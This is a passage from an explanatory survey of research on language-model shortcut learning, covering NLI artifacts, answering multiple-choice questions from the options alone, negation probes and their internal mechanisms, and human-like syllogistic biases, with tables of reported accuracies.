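The models in the 2018 and 2019 tests had been trained on the dataset that contained the clues. Large language models usually answer such questions without fine-tuning on that one dataset, so they should be less likely to learn its shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight large language models on Shortcut Suite, which contains ordinary MultiNLI examples, part of HANS and three altered versions of the MultiNLI examples. The negation version ends each hypothesis with an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red". The position version adds repeated filler such as "red is red", and the style version rewrites the premise in the English of the Bible. None of these changes is meant to affect the correct label.

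The table gives three models' accuracy when they answered directly. For the three HANS rules, it covers only the pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | LLaMA2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 85.6% | 76.2% | 54.3% |
| Lexical overlap | 100.0% | 97.7% | 42.2% |
| Subsequence | 73.5% | 48.6% | 6.0% |
| Constituent | 80.0% | 47.2% | 0.8% |
| Negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 54.6% |
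| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

GPT-4 clearly did not rely on the crudest rule, but LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved much like the models of 2019. It scored 99.7% on the subsequence pairs where the rule works and 6.0% on those where it fails.

GPT-4 did worst on negation, where its accuracy was 31 points lower than on ordinary examples. It also answered "contradiction" more often than on the ordinary examples, as one would expect if it associated negation with that label. The drop probably overstates the effect, because one of the added phrases, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, and a model could reasonably answer that it isn't entailed. GPT-4's score on the ordinary examples may also be too high. According to *MorphNLI* (2025), earlier research found that GPT models had already seen the part of MultiNLI these examples come from.

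Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped. It raised GPT-4's score on the constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0%, and LLaMA2-Chat-13B's from 0.8% to 41.7%. But GPT-4's score on the subsequence pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. Sometimes the written reasoning only justified the shortcut. In one pair, the premise was that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea".

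Later studies still found signs of shortcuts, though their causes are less certain. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large models did better on inferences involving metaphor when the premise and hypothesis shared more words and the sentences were shorter. This is a correlation, and pairs that share few words may simply be harder. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. For example, if most training questions about one subject had the same structure, a model could treat that structure as a sign of the subject. This explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because outsiders cannot check whether those models trained on the relevant instruction data. The study did not cover reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer.

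### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. They can take shortcuts in this process, called in-context learning, too. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that models exploit irrelevant features that correlate with the labels in a prompt, and were surprised to find that larger models did so more.

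Yuan and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary examples. They put three randomly chosen MultiNLI examples in the prompt and tested the models on HANS again. LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the lexical overlap pairs where the rule fails, while it scored 100% on those where the rule works. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stayed at about 58%, so it was not answering "entailment" to everything. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed on the pairs where the rule fails.

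Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models acquired biases from the examples. But three random examples contain little evidence for any rule, so the prompt may instead have triggered a rule the model had learned earlier. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger LLaMA2 models relied more on shortcuts. The trend was clear when the prompt contained examples, where scores on these pairs fell from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6% as model size increased. But without examples, the largest model did much better than the middle one on the other two HANS rules.

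### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four openly available models only the answer options from three tests, ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (common sense). The prompts also contained 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 model-test combinations, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. Only HellaSwag had correct options written by people and wrong ones written by a model, so differences in style may have helped.

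Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they restored the question but left the options blank or made all four identical to the correct answer, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models scored close to the baseline, which makes exact memorisation unlikely, but a model could still recognise the text of a correct option it had seen before.

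The models might also favor certain options regardless of the others, for example by tending to reject options that contain "not". To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted several options including the correct one, they gave it the score expected from guessing among them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options, so cues in the individual options may have been enough there.

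The third possibility was that the models worked out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had them write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the models' own questions helped more than random ones. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the correct option. Its question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of them, so inferring the question explains some of the success but not all of it.

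Newer models can also often choose the right answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, a few models did about as well without the question as with it when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Having the question helped them much more when they reasoned first.

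Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models exploit the options more. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models generally benefited more from the options. They measured the benefit as

E = (A_options − 1/k) − A_free × (k − 1)/k

where A_options is a model's accuracy when it reasons with the options available, A_free is its accuracy without them and k is the number of options. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems without options could reach 70% on a four-option test by guessing the rest. If it scores 90%, E is 20 percentage points.

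Part of this benefit may come from sound reasoning. Trying each option in an equation is a mathematical way to find the answer, though it is easier than solving the equation. But the reasoning models also outperformed the others by an average of 12.6 points when they received only the options.

The lead shrank to 5.3 points when "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options in every question. The reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of cases, apparently because they often suspected a trick question. The smaller lead therefore may not mean that the models had been relying on the presence of a correct answer.

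*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models were given the question, but in only 15 when they were given just the options. In Raman and colleagues' comparison, many of the reasoning models were also newer than the others and had received additional training, which may account for some of their advantage.

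### Shortcut or legitimate inference?

A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question isn't necessarily relying on an artifact. *BenchMarker* gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only option related to drinks. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of and choose the can because it guesses that the question is about recycling.

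The models' written reasoning offers some evidence about which method they use. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* examined 180 reasoning traces in which models saw only the answer options of ARC questions. Some models used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, and 9% when it chose a wrong one. Superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Reasoning traces do not always reveal how a model reached its answer, but these passed several checks. For instance, when the researchers secretly made two options identical or replaced one with nonsense, the models either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

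Changing the options gives more direct evidence. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model again picked the odd one out, this time the glass bottle.

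None of this establishes what a model does when it has the question, since it may guess from the options only when the question is missing. Researchers could settle this by adapting the design that Niven and Kao used for warrants, keeping the same options but writing two questions with different correct answers. A model that relied on the options alone would give the same answer both times and get at most one right, even if it had inferred a likely question from them.

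Another approach is to remove the answer options so that models can't exploit them. Chandak and colleagues have models answer in their own words, and a second model checks whether each answer matches a reference answer. This changed the ranking of several models significantly, which suggests that multiple-choice scores had partly reflected how well each model used the options.

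## What have probes of comparison and negation shown, from 2019 to 2026?

A model can answer a question correctly without reasoning, or fail because of the wording even though it has the skill. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with probes, which are tests built to isolate one ability. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) used eight probes to test which reasoning skills BERT and RoBERTa had learned from pretraining alone. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text.

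The table shows a shortened example of each task and how RoBERTa-large, the strongest model overall, scored without training on it. The last two tasks have longer answers, and the models needed some training before they could choose among them.

| Task | Example | RoBERTa-large | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age comparison | A 21-year-old is (younger/older) than a 35-year-old | 98% | 50% |
| Size comparison | An airplane is (larger/smaller) than a house | 84% | 50% |
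| Antonyms and negation | It was (not/really) hot, it was really cold | 75% | 50% |
| Shared category | A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of (vehicle/airplane/boat) | 45% | 33% |
| Three ages | Of people aged 23, 38 and 31, the (first/second/third) is oldest | 29% | 33% |
| Frequency | A chicken (never/rarely/sometimes/often/always) has horns | 14% | 20% |
| Two properties | What is usually at hand and used for writing? (pen/spoon/computer) | – | 33% |
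| Two linked facts | When did a certain musician's band form? (1978/1977/1980) | – | 33% |

On half of the tasks, every model did poorly compared with the controls. For example, RoBERTa-large called a crow and a horse both a type of "bird", which is true only of the crow.

### What success and failure prove

A model that does well on a task after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning examples rather than had it beforehand. Talmor and colleagues therefore combined several tests.

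In the zero-shot test, a model with no training on the task is given a sentence with a gap, and its answer is the option to which it assigns a higher probability. RoBERTa-large chose correctly between "younger" and "older" 98% of the time, while BERT-large scored 50%, no better than guessing.

A model might have the skill but fail because the wording is unfamiliar, so Talmor and colleagues also fine-tuned part of each model on 62 to 4,000 examples and plotted its accuracy as a learning curve. A model that already has the skill should need only a few examples. For the age task, the training ages ran from 43 to 120 and the test ages from 15 to 38, so memorising particular pairs of numbers would not help.

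The no-language control removes nearly all the words. An age question becomes "24 ___ 55", with "blah" standing for "older" and "ya" for "younger". If a model learns this version as quickly as the full one, its knowledge of English does not help it with the task. RoBERTa-large was almost always right with the full sentence and stayed at chance without it. For a variant of BERT, the full sentence raised accuracy by only 15 points on average, so this model probably learned part of the task during fine-tuning. On the frequency task, the best version of BERT reached 57% after fine-tuning, but a simple network without BERT's pretraining reached 56%.

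Talmor and colleagues note that a model that does well on such a test without training on the task has the skill, but one that does badly may have failed because of the wording. They tried several wordings of each task and kept the one on which the models did best on average, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

RoBERTa-large's 98% accuracy shows that it could compare typical human ages in a familiar kind of sentence, but not that it could compare numbers in general. In the same paper, the model was right 76% of the time when given birth years instead of ages. Accuracy fell to 12% when ordinary ages were put into the birth-year sentence, so that it compared, say, a person born in the year 21 with one born in the year 35. The person with the lower number is still the older one, but the model was treating the numbers as ages and ignoring the word "born". When years were put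 into the age sentence, making people about 2,000 years old, the model always answered "older".

Talmor and colleagues also checked whether differences in training text explained why RoBERTa did better than BERT on some tasks and worse on others. They compared how often each task's words appeared in the two models' training texts, and found that the difference correlated only weakly (0.22) with which model did better. Single-word frequency therefore explains little of the difference in performance, though they did not check the frequency of phrases or facts.

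Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, repeated the probes with 29 models, including GPT-2 and Google's T5. Without training on the tasks, none did substantially better on the three-age and frequency tasks than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not reliably better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, most models solved the three-age task perfectly or almost perfectly. They could therefore learn the skill, although pretraining had not taught it to them.

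Lialin and colleagues also showed that the wording of a task can change which model scores higher. On the original antonym task, the smallest GPT-2 scored 53.3% and the second largest 59.0%. When they asked instead whether two sentences were synonyms, the smallest model rose to 59.6% and the second largest fell to 46.8%.

### "Birds cannot fly"

Negation makes a good probe because one short word reverses the truth of a sentence without changing its other words. The antonym task tests whether a model can put "not" in the right place. Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested whether models take account of a "not" already in the sentence, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They created 42,867 negated sentences by adding a negation to factual sentences with a missing word.

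BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. Its top answers also implied that a beagle is not a type of dog and that Platonism is not named after Plato. On the two largest groups of facts, BERT-large gave the same top answer with and without the negation in 45.0% and 54.2% of cases. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figures were 89.4% and 80.5%.

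Kassner and Schütze also compared how the models ranked all the possible answers. Adding "not" to a sentence about where Einstein was born generally changed the ranking less than replacing Einstein with Newton. The models apparently chose words associated with the subject and largely ignored the negation.

This test is a somewhat unfair way to judge a model trained to predict text, because text about penguins and ostriches may well contain the words "birds cannot fly". Few people write about where somebody was *not* born, and the model has to fill the gap even if it has no good answer. Models sometimes gave sensible answers. For sentences saying that the capital of a country "is not ___", the top answers included "known" and "mentioned", which are more natural there than the name of another city.

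In a second test, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word before sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. After "Talk? Birds can ___", it predicted "talk". The most misleading words were wrong answers to which the model had already assigned a fairly high probability, such as "Prussia?" before a sentence about where Munich is located. In most groups of facts, these words made BERT-large get well over half of the sentences wrong, and the effect usually remained large even when 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" came in between. Random words did much less harm in most groups. Because words tend to recur in ordinary text, repeating a recent word is a reasonable way to predict text, but a poor way to answer questions.

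### A language with as many negative sentences as positive ones

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT was bad at negation because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones. To test this, they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of both. The language had 200 invented subjects and 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". The subjects belonged to ten groups, and all members of a group had the same properties. If a subject x was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true.

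For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained all the true sentences. For each of the others, it contained only the positive or only the negative sentences, and the missing ones were used as the test. For example, a model trained on "x is good" had to complete "x is not ___" with "bad". It could infer this from the meaning of "not" or from training sentences about other members of x's group.

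According to the paper's main results, BERT correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of the unseen ones. The appendix instead reports a test accuracy of about 50%, which is chance level because half of the adjectives are true of any subject. A score of 20% would mean that BERT produced more false completions than true ones, perhaps because it predicted adjectives it had seen with the same subject. Either way, it had memorised the text without learning to generalise from it. Accuracy on unseen sentences stayed flat throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

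The rarity of negation can't be the whole explanation, since BERT still failed when half of the sentences were negative. It also did just as badly on unseen positive sentences, although it could have completed these from other members of the group. Its failure may be due as much to difficulty generalising from a small, repetitive text as to a problem with negation. A larger and more varied text with plenty of negation might have worked better.

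Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned BERT to label complete sentences as true or false, and it labeled every unseen sentence correctly. BERT's architecture could therefore handle negation, at least in this tiny language. The comparison changes two things at once, because the model received labels and also had an easier task, choosing between "true" and "false" instead of finding a word, but it still supports their explanation that the pretraining objective is partly responsible. Predicting missing words encourages a model to complete a sentence like similar sentences in its training text, and the sentence most similar to a negative one is often its positive counterpart.

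### What is not the capital of Spain?

Much newer models still often ignore negation in short questions. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a good answer to the second question. The pairs cover general knowledge, fictional people and pictures, and the negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

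The table shows how often each model answered the original questions correctly and how often it then gave the same answer when the question was negated.

| Model | Original question correct | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
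| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. One would expect the opposite from a person, who needs to know that Madrid is the capital to rule it out.

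These rates probably overstate how often the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, misunderstand negation in ordinary use. Yoon and colleagues do not state whether the models could reason in writing before answering, which might have helped them take the "not" into account. The questions are also unnatural. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a helpful assistant might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but told it to ignore whether a question was natural. The remaining questions include "Who is never the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"

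The wording of a negation can also greatly affect accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? They negated some questions with a different adjective ("Is it incorrect that ...?") and others with "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?"). The two forms are logically equivalent, but accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points.

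Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be normal in English. People often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to invite agreement, and would answer "yes" if the statement after it were correct. Hasan and colleagues recognise this problem, but their results don't depend entirely on negation. Most of the models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. To expose this bias, they calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", and took the lower figure, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on this measure.

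The format of the answer also affects scores. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether two small models could identify the part of a sentence that a negation affects. In "I do not call customer service often", this is everything from "call" to "often". After ten examples, Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the phrase, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word, and 0% when it had to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. Copying out the phrase already requires finding its last word, so the lower scores mostly reflect trouble learning the format from examples. Even the best score was only about 20 points above the 55.7% reached by a simple baseline.

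### Models react to "not" and still choose the wrong word

Models also have trouble with more natural sentences, so odd questions can't explain all the failures. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and compared the scores that a model gave to a correct word ("dog") and an incorrect one ("frog"). Each prompt also had a positive version with "indeed" in place of "not", which made "frog" the correct answer in this example. They used 162 questions in four different wordings.

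Zhou and colleagues tested six models with about seven billion parameters each, using versions that had only been pretrained. The models preferred the correct word in 92% to 97% of cases on the positive prompts, but in only 45% to 58% on the negated ones. The result was similar when they averaged the scores of several correct and several incorrect words, so it does not depend on the choice of "dog" and "frog".

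They also measured whether the negation had any effect in the right direction. A model counts as sensitive to the negation in a pair of prompts if

score(dog, "not") − score(frog, "not") > score(dog, "indeed") − score(frog, "indeed")

Suppose "dog" scores 6 points below "frog" in the positive prompt and 1 point below it in the negated prompt. The model still prefers "frog", so its answer is wrong, but it counts as sensitive because the negation narrowed the gap by 5 points. All six models were sensitive in more than 95% of cases. The measure is undemanding, since even a tiny shift counts, but it does show that these models aren't simply ignoring the word "not", as the results for BERT might suggest they are.

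### The attention heads that favour "frog"

To find out why the correct shift was too small, Zhou and colleagues looked inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, often about 30. Each layer contains many attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. At the gap after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for example, one head might bring in information from "amphibian" and another from "animal". Each head's weights determine how much it takes from each earlier word. Each layer's artificial neurons then process the information at each position separately.

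Zhou and colleagues switched off attention heads by letting them attend only to the current position and the start-of-text marker. Doing this from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts in all six models, including from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Accuracy on the positive prompts barely changed. Some of the later heads had evidently been raising the score of "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contained "not".

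For each model, Zhou and colleagues reported the layer that gave the best result on these same prompts, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

The bias appeared early in OLMo 2's pretraining. Across saved checkpoints, accuracy on the negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the drop suggests that the model first learned which words go together and only later learned to adjust for negation. It was already sensitive to negation at an early stage, but not enough to overcome these word associations.

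This bias can't come from artifacts in labelled datasets, because the models had not yet trained on any particular task. The classifiers trained on SNLI had almost the opposite problem, since they gave "not" too much weight as a sign of contradiction. The bias also doesn't look like an imitation of human errors, since people seldom make this mistake. The more likely cause is that related words often occur together in the training text and next-word prediction rewards a model for learning this. The OLMo 2 results do not separate the effect of the text from the effect of the training objective.

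### Building "not gas" or suppressing "Madrid"

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model could reach the correct answer when naming an animal that is not an amphibian. In suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that directly raises the scores of suitable answers, such as mammals.

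Zhou and colleagues found evidence for both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. In the middle layers, other heads carry the combined information to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. They then calculated which words the output of these middle heads made more or less likely. The output made "solid" more likely for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

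To check this on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had another language model read the ten most favoured words from each of nine layers. In over 80% of the examples, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". It also looked for signs of suppression, such as words related to "gas" among those the heads made least likely, and found them in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction is the main mechanism. But with up to 90 words per example, some matches could be due to chance, and the judging model accepted some weak ones. In the example in its instructions, "Remaining" counted as evidence for "not biodegradable".

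Yoon and colleagues put more emphasis on suppression. In Gemma 3 12B, their main example, negation had three effects:

- Heads that normally help to retrieve "Madrid" took less information from the word "Spain".
- Other heads took more from words such as "the capital of", which kept the answer within the category of cities.
- Certain neurons favoured a particular city, such as Paris, and tended to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was.

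This process works for Spain but could easily fail for France, because the alternative the model usually gives is then the answer it has to avoid. The models did repeat the original answer more often when it was also their most common answer to negated questions of the same type. However, this comparison may be partly circular, since an answer that a model keeps repeating is likely to become its most common one.

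The two accounts may differ because the papers used different test questions. "Not gas" leaves only a few possibilities, which a model can represent as a category of its own. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes one city without indicating which other city to choose. The models also differed, since Yoon and colleagues used versions trained further after pretraining. Both papers found some suppression and some promotion of alternatives, so they disagree mostly about which matters more.

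Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to later heads that counteract the negation, while Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction itself is often too weak. In successful cases, negation reduced the share of attention that one important head in Gemma gave to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its original answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

To test this explanation, Yoon and colleagues artificially strengthened the correction in 606 cases where Gemma had repeated its answer. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons reduced the repetition rate from 100% to 58.6%. Blocking the information that five attention heads took from words such as "Spain" reduced it only to 94.9%, so these heads seem to matter much less. More than half of the failures remained even when the researchers did both. They found no evidence that these heads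 had retrieved the original answer more strongly in the failed cases, so the link between confidence and repetition remains unexplained.

### Training a model to obey "not"

If the correction goes in the right direction but is too weak, training could make it stronger. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B. They compared the scores that the model gave to possible first words of the answer with and without the negation, and then exaggerated the difference:

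target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

The multiplier β is at least 1, and they normally chose the smallest value that put another word ahead of the original answer by at least as much as the original answer had led the runner-up. A more confident answer therefore needed a stronger correction.

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the ordinary question, and negation changes these scores to 8 and 7. Madrid has lost 2 points and Paris has gained 1, but Madrid is still ahead. The target scores multiply both changes by a factor β, chosen so that Paris leads by 4, as Madrid originally did. Solving (6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4 gives a β of about 2.7, and targets of about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. The model trains to match these targets, and the researchers do not have to tell it which city to name.

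They compared this method with three standard ones, training on questions from a single source. The table shows the results on new questions from that source. The last column gives the share of answers that were the most common answer for that type of question.

| Training method | Changed the answer | New answer of the right kind | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 9.1% |
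| Exaggerating the model's own correction | 96.6% | 99.9% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning on a different answer | 96.8% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Penalising the original answer | 99.95% | 54.0% | 24.8% |
| Rewarding a preference for a different answer | 100.0% | 42.8% | 26.4% |

The new method also worked on the five other sources, where the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. It had little effect on scores on general ability tests. Two of the standard methods stopped the model from outputting "Madrid", but the replacement was often not a city.

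Ordinary fine-tuning looks successful if the score counts only changed answers of the right kind. The training data paired each negated question with an answer taken at random from another question of the same type. Nothing in the question indicated which answer to choose, so the model could do about as well in training by learning one stock answer for each type. This failed whenever the negation ruled out the stock answer. In those cases, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% before fine-tuning to 18.8% afterwards, so the model had become worse at negation while its average score improved.

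## Do models commit the same fallacies as people?

Testing whether models imitate bad human reasoning requires errors that people make often, which excludes mistakes with negation. Psychologists have studied many common errors in syllogisms, which are arguments whose two premises link two groups through a third.

### How people judge syllogisms

Each statement in a syllogism takes one of four forms: "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" or "Some A are not B". The premises share one term, and the conclusion connects the other two. There are 64 pairs of premises (four forms for the first, four for the second, and four ways to arrange the terms). If every group has at least one member, 27 of these pairs support a conclusion and the other 37 don't.

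*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how content misleads people. Many people accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the essay writers might all be people who aren't students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form, that all students read, some people who read are professors, and so some students are professors.

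Lampinen and colleagues summarise a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard in which people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. People also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. According to *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, people usually accept a believable but invalid conclusion more readily than a valid but unbelievable one.

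Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes several theories. In one, people accept believable conclusions uncritically and examine only the unbelievable ones. In another, they imagine a situation that fits the premises and look for a counterexample only if they find the conclusion hard to believe. Neither theory says that people learn the bias from other people's arguments, so a model might not need to either.

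### The first comparisons

In a study first released in 2022, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Like people, all the models did better on syllogisms when the conclusion's plausibility matched its validity. People and models both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Logic had more effect on the answers of people, GPT-3.5 and two of the PaLM 2 models when the conclusion was unbelievable. Even among problems of the same kind, models tended to do worse on the ones that people found harder.

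The similarity was weaker on the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People often choose the 3 instead of the 7, but nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

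Models also did better with realistic rules, and the difference was clear in three of the five. However, the large models generally outperformed people on this task and made different mistakes. The cards and rules were new, but the puzzle is famous, so the models' training data may have included explanations of how to solve it.

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people. It removed the influence of belief by using unrelated terms such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers". The choices were eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". On the 27 pairs of premises that support a conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. Larger models were generally more accurate, though the largest did slightly worse than the second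 largest.

The models nevertheless shared some human fallacies. If no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This is wrong, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. Only 3% of people's answers gave this conclusion. The three syllogisms on which people most consistently gave the same wrong answer also stood out in PaLM 2's results, and the larger models matched the human pattern more closely.

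The order of the terms partly explains why this syllogism is hard. When the premises run from artists to bakers and from bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that run from artists to chemists, but the correct conclusion here runs from chemists to artists. All four PaLM 2 models showed the same bias, somewhat more strongly than people.

The models also differed clearly from people. They almost never answered "nothing follows", although this was correct for 37 of the 64 pairs of premises. People avoid this answer too, but much less. The models avoided it partly because of how Eisape and colleagues put the question, since another format could elicit it. Llama 2, which they tested separately, struggled with some syllogisms that people find easy, such as those with the premises "some A are B" and "all B are C".

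Eisape and colleagues conclude that models often mimic human biases in their training data, but they did not examine that data. The artists fallacy could also arise from misapplying a valid pattern. If *all* artists are bakers and *no* bakers are chemists, then no artists are chemists. A person or a model that had learned this valid pattern only roughly could apply it to the wrong premises without having seen anyone else make the mistake.

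### Measuring the content effect

The models in these comparisons are long out of date. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten newer Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from groups of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions ("Some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("Some dogs are cats"). The models had to classify each argument as valid or invalid.

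Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average of two differences in accuracy:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, true − valid, false) + (invalid, false − invalid, true)]

The table shows results for five of the models, with accuracies for direct answers. "Valid, true" means accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions, and the other labels follow the same pattern. A score of 1 means that plausibility alone decides the model's answers, and 0 means that it has no overall influence.

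| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 28.7% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 89.7% | 74.7% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 80.8% | 67.5% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 81.7% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 93.1% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| Content effect, direct answer | 0.418 | 0.348 | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.182 |
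| Content effect, written reasoning | 0.147 | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.021 |

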